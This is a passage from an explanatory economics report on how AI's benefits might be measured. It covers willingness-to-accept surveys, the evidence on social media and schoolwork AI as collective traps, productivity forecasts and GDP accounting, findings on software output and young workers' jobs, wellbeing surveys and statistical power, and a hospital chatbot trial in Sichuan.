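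A few refusals out of distrust would also affect the estimate. Someone who clicks "no" because she distrusts strangers offering money looks the same in the data as someone who wouldn't give up AI for $500. Each 1 per cent of respondents who would refuse any offer accounts for $5 a month of the mean and about $7 billion a year of the total. The researchers screened for inattentive people and removed the few who failed, but an attentive respondent can still distrust an offer.

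The cap matters less for comparisons over time, provided that every survey uses the same one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue similarly that if a bias affects every survey alike, the changes are more informative than the levels. But the growth rate also depends on the starting figure. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports growth of 54 per cent from $112 billion, while the researchers' own starting figure of $116 billion gives 48 per cent.

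### What Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out

The answers were hypothetical, since nobody had to spend a month without AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the resulting bias first among their limitations. They also acknowledge that people who join online survey panels may be more comfortable with technology than other people. They reduce this problem by surveying only AI users and taking the number of users from another source, but users on a survey website could still differ from other users.

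Correcting some of the omissions would raise the estimate. People might want more than twelve times the monthly payment to give up AI for a year, because in that time they would miss it for things like a tax return, an illness or a job search. They may also forget the AI inside search engines and customer service when they consider the offer. The user count also excludes people over 64, some of whom use AI.

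The surveys also cover only one rich country. A farmer in Kenya with a cheap phone and few doctors nearby might value a chatbot more than an office worker in Ohio does, or might hardly use one. Multiplying $124.50 by the number of users worldwide would therefore give a total mostly unsupported by evidence.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their study is "not a full welfare analysis". Besides profits, it leaves out effects such as addiction, lost expertise and faster scientific discovery. About 20 per cent of the survey's respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that technology such as AI would eliminate their job within five years. One of them could still refuse $500 to give up her chatbot for a month, because giving it up would not save her job. Her answer would count as a gain of $500, but her fear of losing her job would not be counted.

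### When people want a product they wish did not exist

Her case points to a more basic objection. People considering the Stanford offer imagine losing AI while everyone else keeps it, but measuring AI's benefit to humanity requires a comparison with a world where nobody has it. The two comparisons give different results whenever one person's use of AI makes life harder for people who don't use it.

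The job-seeker with the cover letter might demand $200 to give up her chatbot for a month, since every other applicant would still have one. She might also pay $50 for nobody to have one. The Stanford method would record a benefit of $200, even though she judges herself worse off because chatbots exist.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether social media creates a *product market trap*, in which people use a product although they would prefer it not to exist. In a study of more than 1,000 American college students, they asked users of TikTok and Instagram for three valuations.

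The researchers first asked the usual willingness-to-accept (WTA) question: how much money would each student need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on? The average answer for TikTok was $55. They then asked the same question assuming that other participating students at the university had also received requests to deactivate for money. The average fell to $39, since TikTok is less useful when fewer friends are on it. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or would need to receive, for all participants at their university to deactivate, including themselves. TikTok users were willing to pay an average of $24 for this.

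| Situation for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only I leave | want $55 | want $47 |
| I leave after others have received offers to leave | want $39 | want $37 |
| All participants leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Unlike the Stanford answers, the students' answers could have real consequences. Students knew that a later random draw might lead to an actual payment and deactivation, so exaggerating could cost them money. The campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. Bursztyn and colleagues found that those who thought it more likely gave the platforms an even lower value.

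The difference between the two kinds of valuation is easy to write down. Let u(1, X) be what someone gets from using a product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) what she gets from not using it. Setting the price aside:

individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

product market surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Individual surplus compares using the product with being left out while others use it. Product market surplus compares using it with a world in which nobody has it. Bursztyn and colleagues set the value of that world, u(0, 0), to zero, so the two measures differ by u(0, X), the benefit or loss from being a non-user among users. For TikTok, the averages of $55 and −$24 imply that being left out is $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody uses it. The usual WTA question counts avoiding that loss as a benefit of TikTok.

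The students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay even more to have them switched off. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that including non-users raised the average payment to switch off TikTok from $24 to $43. Among users who wished the platforms gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps, people valued the apps' existence positively, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them, so the earlier result isn't simply a dislike of technology companies or phones. In a 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44 per cent of people who had bought luxury brands similarly said they would prefer a world without them, although the questions were only hypothetical.

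Only 57 per cent of the students who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to leave a platform may like it less than others do. The experiment's measures also don't fully agree, since 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on TikTok's presence on campus but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some of them wanted a month's break, not a permanent end. Still, the experiment shows that a product can have a large positive WTA among people who, on average, would pay to be rid of it. A high WTA for AI therefore isn't enough to show that AI has made its users better off.

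### Parents and AI for schoolwork

Several of the same researchers then looked for a similar pattern in AI. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues studied about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Parents stated the most they would pay for their child to have a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60. They gave an answer for each of four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their area used AI. One participant in a hundred would receive either the subscription or money, depending on a random draw and on their answer for the situation closest to the true share. The rules were so hard to follow that only half of the parents who reached the comprehension question passed it, and the researchers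 excluded the rest, according to *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), the working paper behind the article.

Parents would pay $1.83 more for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of teenagers using AI. A rise from 20 to 80 per cent therefore added about $11, or more than 60 per cent, to what they would pay. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the fear of a child falling behind. The increase alone doesn't show that parents are trapped, since they might reasonably take a tool's popularity as a sign of quality. But in follow-up experiments, telling parents that more teenagers used AI didn't significantly change their opinion of its quality or their support for a ban.

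The researchers also told some parents about an experiment in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20 per cent lower on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's skills, but they would pay almost exactly as much for the subscription as other parents. They were, however, more likely to support a ban. In the main experiment, 57 per cent of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of parents who had heard only about its short-term benefits. An individual parent can consistently hold both views, because if everyone else's child has AI, refusing it puts your own child at a disadvantage now, even if AI harms the whole class later.

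The effect on willingness to pay is good evidence that the value people place on AI depends partly on who else has it. At least in schoolwork, some of what a WTA survey would count as benefit is protection against other people's use. But the study doesn't show that AI as a whole is a trap like TikTok on campus. Bursztyn and colleagues never asked parents what they would pay to switch AI off for every student, so there is no figure to compare with the students' $24. The question about a ban was hypothetical, and without the warning about skills, fewer than half of the parents supported a ban. Most participants already had access to a free version, so the payments measured the value of an upgrade.

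School is also unusually competitive, because marks and university places depend on how a student compares with others. AI may work similarly in job applications or among colleagues competing for a promotion, but it needn't when someone asks for a recipe or help understanding a hospital letter. In the Stanford survey, 83 per cent of users turned to AI for information and 49 per cent used it for their jobs, so it probably resembles a navigation app for some purposes and TikTok for others. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that firms and countries racing to adopt AI face the same pressure as parents, but they did not test this parallel.

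Other people's AI use can also help those who don't use it, for example when a researcher uses AI to find a better drug. Then u(0, X) is positive and the usual WTA question understates the benefit. An AI version of the campus study would separate these cases. Researchers would ask the members of a profession, or the people of a town, how much they would want to be paid if all of them went without AI for a month, and compare that with how much each would want for giving it up alone.

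## Output, productivity and jobs

Official statistics cover AI's effects on wages, profits and employment, most of which researchers miss if they only ask users what AI is worth to them. The statistics also include people who have never used a chatbot. If AI makes a country richer, its GDP should eventually rise, and if AI replaces workers faster than new jobs appear, employment should eventually fall. But output and employment change for many reasons, and so far AI's effect on them has been small enough that economists disagree about it.

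### How AI enters GDP

GDP counts final goods and services. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, and a new data centre counts as investment, although statisticians subtract the value of any imported chips. A law firm's subscription counts as neither, because the firm uses AI to produce something else. If the firm charges a client $10,000 and spends $500 of that on AI, GDP rises by $10,000, not $10,500. The firm's use of AI raises GDP further only if it helps the lawyers take on more cases or handle them better.

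Economists also compare output with what went into producing it. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital together, so it rises when a country gets more out of the same workers and machines. A factory that buys a second machine for every worker may raise its labour productivity without raising its TFP.

### Hulten's rule and the forecasts

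Economists have also based forecasts on Hulten's rule, the theorem that Anthropic applied to its usage records. In its simplest form:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × cost saving

Suppose road freight makes up 3 per cent of the economy and driverless lorries cut its cost by 10 per cent. The country can move the same goods with 0.3 per cent less of its labour and capital, and use what it saves to produce something else. Multiplying the industry's share by the cost reduction gives an approximation that works best for small changes.

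Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the rule to the United States over ten years. Using an existing classification of tasks, he counted 20 per cent of American work, weighted by wages, as exposed to AI. A study of computer vision suggested that businesses could profitably automate 23 per cent of exposed tasks within a decade, so AI would affect

20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy

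For the saving, he averaged two experiments. ChatGPT had helped people finish short writing tasks 40 per cent faster, and an AI assistant had sped up customer service by 14 per cent. The average is a 27 per cent saving in labour costs, which Acemoglu converted to 14.4 per cent of all costs because production also uses capital. The gain in TFP over ten years is then

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy to learn. He expects much smaller savings on tasks where success depends on context and is hard to define, and allowing for these lowers his estimate to 0.53 per cent.

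The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used the same method and got an estimate more than twice as large. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon expects AI to raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. He took the 23 per cent from the same computer-vision study and began with a similar saving in labour costs, about 25 per cent. The main difference is that he puts the exposed share of the economy at 40 per cent instead of 20.

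Both shares come from the same classification. One of its categories contains tasks in which AI could do between 50 and 90 per cent of the work. Its creators gave that category a score of 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half, so he left those tasks out. Arnon included them. Changing only the exposed share in Acemoglu's calculation, from 20 to 40 per cent, raises the result from 0.66 to 1.32 per cent.

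Anthropic's January 2026 forecast is much higher, at an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, which adds up to about 20 per cent over ten years. Much of the difference comes from the assumed time saving. Claude's estimates of how long an average task takes with and without AI imply a saving of about 92 per cent.

| Forecast | Share of the economy affected | Saving where people use AI | Gain |
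|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% of labour costs | 0.66% in TFP over ten years |
| Arnon | Just under 10%, rising to about 15% | 25% of labour costs, rising to 40% | 1.5% in TFP and GDP by 2035 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Tasks common in Claude's records | About 92% of the time for an average task | About 20% in labour productivity over ten years, if every attempt succeeds |

None of these savings is a good basis for a forecast today. Acemoglu's savings come from experiments with AI tools from 2023 or earlier, which were much weaker than current ones. Anthropic's are recent, but nobody timed the users. The 23 per cent figure that Acemoglu and Arnon both use is also uncertain, because both extended a finding about computer vision to every kind of AI. If the figure were 50 per cent, Acemoglu's result would be 1.44 per cent.

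Acemoglu also left out AI's effect on scientific discovery because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years. Arnon left out both this effect and new products. Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent is therefore an upper limit only for readers who accept his assumptions, and those who expect AI to speed up research have no reason to accept his assumption about discovery.

### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

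In 1987 the economist Robert Solow pointed out that businesses were buying computers everywhere while productivity figures showed hardly any effect. Economists call this the *Solow paradox*. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, many years after computers had become common in offices.

One explanation is that a firm has to reorganize before it benefits from a new technology. Suppose each of a firm's 100 employees produces one unit a day. For a year, ten of them stop their usual work to learn AI tools and redesign the firm's procedures. Output falls to 90 units a day, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. Those ten people have also produced valuable knowledge of how to use AI, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. The next year all 100 return to their usual work and produce 1.2 units each. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2 units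 per employee, although the firm is only 20 per cent more productive than at the start.

Economists including Erik Brynjolfsson use the term *productivity J-curve* for a pattern in which measured productivity dips and then climbs above its old level, roughly tracing the letter J on a graph. A useful technology can therefore look disappointing at first. But a firm that wasted a year on a useless technology would have the same dip, so we can't conclude from a dip alone that a rise will follow.

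### Measuring AI production

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, accept that AI's effects may take time, but argue that AI production is also hard to see in GDP. Spending on AI is scattered across dozens of industries. Businesses buy much of the output to produce other goods and services, and AI improves faster than statistical agencies are used to adjusting for.

They therefore built their own measure. From data on electricity use and chips they estimated how much computing AI performed in the United States, and they valued it at the price of renting the chips. The total was $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.42 times as much. Meanwhile the price of AI output at a given level of performance was falling by about 94 per cent a year, so each dollar bought about 16 times more. For the answers that AI systems produce, the growth in volume was therefore

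2.42 × 16 ≈ 39 times in one year

The training of new models grew more slowly. Together, answers and training grew by more than 2,000 per cent in 2025.

Korinek and McKelvey's measure is useful for tracking the capacity of the AI industry, but it does not measure how much people benefit from AI. The 39-fold increase did not make anyone 39 times better off. If the price of a chatbot's recipes falls by 94 per cent, a family can afford 16 times as many recipes but still eats one dinner a night. Korinek and McKelvey adjust for quality with benchmark tests, and they acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain.

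They also calculate "AI GDP" by imagining that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that imports electricity and labour and exports answers. The island's GDP in 2025 was about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of American airlines. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, although he did this research in his other posts.

### Using AI or building data centres

Economists disagree about how much of the growth in American productivity in 2025 and 2026 comes from using AI and how much from building the data centres that run it. Korinek and McKelvey wrote in May 2026 that productivity statistics had "barely ticked up" and that the only visible effect of AI was investment in data centres.

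Data centres can raise labour productivity even if no user of AI gets any more done, because they produce a great deal with very few workers. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that data-centre staff cost about $0.4 billion in 2025, compared with $219 billion for the computing. When an industry like that grows, it raises the economy's average output per hour, just as a new oil field does in a small country whose farmers and teachers work as before.

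Estimates of what AI use contributed in 2025 vary widely. Arnon estimates from his forecasting model, rather than from observation, that AI added 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth that year, because most businesses had yet to deploy the tools and learn to use them. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP would have grown by an extra 4 percentage points if all the improvement in AI's quality had passed directly into final products. They present that as an upper limit and don't claim that official figures are currently missing much.

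Better evidence would come from the industries that buy AI. If insurers and accountants start to produce more per hour with the same equipment, data-centre construction can't be the direct cause. Total factor productivity is also more informative here than labour productivity, because it accounts for the extra capital.

### From code to finished software

Software is a good place to look for such gains because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with other developers at the same time would have been misleading, because many who seemed not to use AI were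 using it privately.

The developers used three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as they type; agents that write code alongside them; and autonomous agents that work on a task alone. With all three, the number of *commits* (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180 per cent. The effect was smaller at later stages of the work.

| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
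|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposed changes for others to review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The comparison between 180 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect of autonomous agents on releases, because these agents can't release software themselves. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, still far more than the 30 per cent rise in releases.

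Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding whether a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so extra code is a poor replacement for missing reviewers. A simplified version of their model has one stage of coding, a, and one of human review, h, with equal weights:

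output = (½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If a and h both start at 1, output is 1. Raising a to 2.8 while holding h at 1 raises output to only 1.24, and an unlimited amount of code could not raise it above 1.26.

More releases don't necessarily give people more useful software. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. A growing share of new apps attracted hardly any users. The data can't show whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't discovered them yet.

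The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may be where much of the gain is. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and someone who starts using it at the beginning of a big project would have written more code anyway. The researchers matched people on their earlier activity to reduce this problem, and checked the method by applying it to ordinary coding tools. But the gains shrink at every stage of production, which is a reason to distrust any forecast that puts the time saved on a single task straight into Hulten's rule. For example, an employee may finish a press release 40 per cent sooner but wait just as long for her manager to approve it.

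### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI replaces workers, beginners may be among the first affected, since employers often give them routine work that textbooks and manuals already describe. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records from ADP, which handles payrolls for other firms. The records covered 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

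They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives

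0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other occupations. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employment of young people in exposed jobs fell because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. If AI caused the decline, the harm falls largely on people who were never hired, and lay-off counts don't include them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist with their own work.

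The 19 per cent is a difference between two groups, not the share of young people who lost work to AI. If a graduate becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so the gap widens even though nobody is out of work. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 per cent.

The gap also shrinks when the researchers adjust for other differences between occupations. At firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced the gap to 9.1 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8.0 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

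The effect of adjusting for education is hard to interpret. Graduates may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, which would justify the adjustment. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, the adjustment also removes part of AI's own effect. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and that the researchers can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

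### The remote-work explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that many studies have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. Most jobs that AI can do from a computer are ones people can do from home, so AI and remote work affect largely the same occupations. The rank correlation between occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to remote work is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, both of which are harder remotely.

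Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed either AI or remote work alone, higher exposure to it predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

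The timing also favours them. Forklightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of hires had already fallen about 5 percentage points from its 2019 level when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A paper by the economist Joshua Mask gives some further support. According to Temple University (2026), he found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, and no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

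But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, their gap fell only from 17.9 points to 15.2. The two studies can both be right, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many young people had jobs in American firms up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of new hires in four countries up to 2025. Remote work also spread in 2020, so anyone who blames it for the whole gap has to explain why the gap was still widening in 2026. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI on employment.

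Unemployment figures don't fully support either side. The Economic Policy Institute, an American research group, reports in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young Americans with and without degrees, although graduates are considerably more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. It concludes that AI probably isn't the main reason for the weak job market. This is a fair argument that AI didn't cause the general weakness, but a smaller effect in particular occupations could easily go unnoticed in national averages.

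Data on individual firms suggest that AI increases junior hiring. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial software company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12 per cent in the two years after adoption. But fast-growing firms may have more money for both AI and new staff. They may also be taking customers from rivals, which then hire fewer people, and a study of only the successful firms would miss that drop in hiring.

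The evidence that young people have found it harder to enter certain office jobs is much stronger than the evidence on how much of this AI has caused. AI is probably part of the cause, since the decline is concentrated where people use AI to automate work and has continued for years after the pandemic.

### When output rises and people fare worse

Even a clear rise in output would not settle whether AI had benefited people. Acemoglu gives an example in which AI raises GDP by 2 per cent and leaves people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 per cent of their consumption. He used an earlier version of the social media research by Bursztyn and colleagues, from which he calculated that each user brought in about $53 a month in revenue while the platforms reduced welfare by about $19. If products like these supply the whole 2 per cent, the loss is

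2% × (19 ÷ 53) ≈ 0.72%

Acemoglu calls the calculation very speculative, but harmful activities do add to GDP. If criminals use AI to attack banks and the banks buy AI to defend themselves, the security spending raises GDP, while customers' money is at best as safe as before. Investment can also raise GDP without an equal gain in welfare, because a country that builds more data centres has less left to consume in the meantime.

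GDP also doesn't record who gets the income. Acemoglu expects AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work, and to reduce the real earnings of women with little education. If national income rises by 3 per cent and the whole increase goes to shareholders, a family that lives on wages gains nothing, and it loses if rents rise.

People can also become better off while output stays flat. An accountant who uses AI to finish her work by three o'clock and goes home to her children produces no more than before. If she agreed to a shorter working day at the same pay, her output per hour would rise, but GDP would stay the same. If she then retired two years early because she had saved enough, GDP and employment would both fall, even though she might be happier.

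## Health, learning and wellbeing across populations

GDP does not count the free time of the accountant who goes home at three, but she might rate her life higher in a survey. Several surveys and indices measure people's lives more directly than GDP does, and some cover most of the world. Few of them record who uses AI, and AI's effect would have to be large to be detectable in any of them. Experiments can detect smaller effects because researchers control who gets the AI, but those done so far have been short and limited to particular hospitals and colleges.

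### Surveys and indices of how lives go

The Gallup World Poll, a yearly survey by the American polling company Gallup, asks people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best possible) and to say which step they are on. The World Happiness Report, an annual study of wellbeing, ranks countries by their average answer. Its editors prefer this single question to an index because it lets people decide for themselves how much things like health and family matter, whereas in an index researchers have to choose the weights.

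Gallup interviews about 1,000 people a year in most countries, by telephone or face to face. The World Happiness Report bases its ranking on three years of answers, which gives it at least 3,000 per country. Gallup also asks whether people felt emotions such as worry or enjoyment the day before, but those answers depend heavily on what happened that day.

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme publishes, uses national statistics instead of people's opinions of their lives. It combines life expectancy, years of schooling and income per person, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

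HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

On the HDI's health scale, a life expectancy of 20 years counts as 0 and 85 years as 1, so each extra year adds 1/65. If a country scores 0.8 on all three scales and its life expectancy rises by a year, its HDI rises from 0.800 to about 0.805. The HDI rises by the same amount whether the extra year comes from cleaner water or from a drug that AI helped to discover. The education scale measures years of schooling, not how much pupils learn. If chatbots did everyone's homework and pupils learned half as much, the HDI would not fall until the lost learning reduced incomes or health.

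The Global Flourishing Study covers more aspects of life, with core questions on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a $43.4 million project that follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries. Because researchers return to the same people, they can see whose lives improved. They can't do this with the World Poll, which uses a new sample each year.

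The United Nations also has its Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims for 2030 that all member states adopted in 2015. Each goal has targets and indicators, such as the share of people who are undernourished. These indicators cover the basic needs of very poor people better than any record of chatbot use, but they also respond to events with much larger effects than AI has had so far. Aspen Digital, a technology programme at the American think tank the Aspen Institute, notes that global hunger surged between 2019 and 2021 and affected about 733 million people in 2023. If an AI tool had helped a million farmers feed their families during that surge, the global figure would still have risen.

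| Instrument | What it tracks | Whose lives, and how often | Does it record AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup World Poll | Life rating from 0 to 10, and yesterday's emotions | About 1,000 people a year in most of some 140 countries | Since 2026 |
| Human Development Index | Life expectancy, schooling and income | Whole countries, yearly | No |
| Global Flourishing Study | Happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and finances | About 200,000 people in 22 countries, with repeated interviews | Not in its core questions |
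| Sustainable Development Goal indicators | Hunger, poverty, health, clean water and many others | Whole countries, at intervals that vary by indicator | No, although one counts internet users |

### Gallup's questions about AI

Gallup added questions about AI to the 2026 World Poll in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that Gallup tested the questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. Most took "AI" to mean chatbots and left out other uses, such as search tools and smart home devices. An abstract definition of AI confused them, so Gallup now names familiar tools and uses. The answers will therefore reveal little about people who encounter AI only in less visible forms, such as a bank's fraud checks or a hospital's scanner.

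The first results cover 37 countries. Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that, on average, 72 per cent of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41 per cent felt worried, sad or angry. The figures add up to more than 100 because people could report several emotions. Gallup had first tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, but many refused to choose. Curiosity about AI is weak evidence of having benefited from it, and in the median country 57 per cent of people had never tried it.

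ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA pese a que la mayoría* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of Singaporeans had used AI, compared with 3 per cent of Malawians. Only 12 per cent of Malawians had heard of it. Gallup asks only people who have heard of AI about its future impact, so the Malawian answers come from about 120 of roughly 1,000 people. Those who answered probably also differ from other Malawians in education and income.

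Respondents also say whether they expect AI to make daily life better, and more than 90 per cent in China and Vietnam said they did. These are public forecasts, which can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The new question about how often people use AI is more useful, because the World Poll also asks people to rate their lives on the ladder. Gallup plans to publish the results for 140 countries in January 2027, and researchers could then compare the life ratings of AI users and non-users in those countries.

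### How large an effect would have to be

Suppose AI raises the life ratings of half a country's people by 0.1 steps on the ladder and does nothing for the other half. The average then rises by 0.05 steps. In a country of 60 million, that is the same total gain as moving 1.5 million people up two steps. Whether a survey would detect the rise depends on how much people's answers vary, and their standard deviation is typically about 2 steps.

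Researchers commonly want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of announcing one when nothing has changed. Those two requirements give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for comparing two years:

respondents per year = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × 2 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 25,000

Gallup usually surveys about 1,000 people, which gives it only about a 9 per cent chance of detecting the change. A survey that found no change would therefore be very weak evidence that AI had no effect. The same formula gives the smallest change that surveys of other sizes could reliably detect.

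| Respondents in each period | Smallest change in the average that researchers would detect 80 per cent of the time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (one country, one year) | 0.25 |
| 3,000 (one country, three years combined) | 0.14 |
| 25,000 | 0.05 |
| 140,000 (140 countries, one year) | 0.02 |

As the last row suggests, combining all the countries would make the sampling error small enough, at least if every country counted equally. If countries were weighted by population, about a third of the result would depend on the interviews in India and China. But prices, wars and epidemics can also move the world's average by 0.05 in a year. A larger sample would measure their combined effect with AI's more precisely, but it wouldn't separate AI's effect from theirs.

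Surveying the same people both years also helps, because someone who is generally cheerful tends to be cheerful both times, which makes the change in her answers less noisy. If answers a year apart have a correlation of 0.6, the required sample falls to 25,000 × (1 − 0.6), or about 10,000. The Global Flourishing Study began with nearly that many, an average of about 9,000 people per country.

Recording who uses AI helps even more, because researchers could then look for the full difference of 0.1 between users and non-users instead of a change of 0.05 in everyone's average. They would need about 6,300 people in each group, all surveyed in one year. But this works only if the two groups would have been equally satisfied without AI, and users in most countries are probably younger and richer than non-users.

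Much larger changes do happen. The *World Happiness Report 2026* shows that the average rating among people under 25 in North America, Australia and New Zealand fell by 0.81 between 2006–2011 and 2020–2025. That is 16 times the change in the example, and it is visible without a special survey. Social media had been widespread for well over a decade by then, yet researchers still disagree about how much of the fall to blame on it. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, the same report finds that feeling they belong at school, rather than feeling they don't, is associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as the gain associated with using social media a little rather than a lot. If AI changed life ratings just as much, the change would be obvious, but its cause could stay in dispute for years.

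### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

Randomized trials avoid much of this trouble because chance alone decides who gets the AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran one at a large public hospital in the Chinese province of Sichuan in June 2025. When patients booked an appointment online with certain doctors, a random half received a link to a medical chatbot, which they could use before the visit to describe their symptoms and ask questions. The analysis covers 11,666 visits to these doctors. The patients were about 45 on average and 44 per cent were farmers, so the trial covers people who rarely appear in studies of AI.

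Patients used the chatbot before only 17 per cent of visits when it was available to them. When it mentioned antibiotics, it added a warning 88 per cent of the time, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest this difference arises because a developer could face legal trouble over a bad drug recommendation, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test.

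The treatment that patients received shifted the same way. Among those offered the chatbot, the share of visits that ended with a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower than the usual 87 per cent, and the share that included a test was 2.7 points higher than the usual 23 per cent. These averages include the many patients who ignored the link. If the offer made no difference to them, the effect on prescriptions among actual users was

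4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points

That is a very large effect for one short conversation, and usage records alone could not have revealed it. But it is an effect on medical care, which doesn't show whether anyone became healthier. Doctors in China often overprescribe, so some patients probably avoided drugs they didn't need, while others may have missed drugs that would have helped. An extra test can find a cancer early or waste the patient's time. Total spending didn't change. Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, but this result was only marginally significant, and it could mean that they had recovered or that they had gone to another hospital. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off overall.

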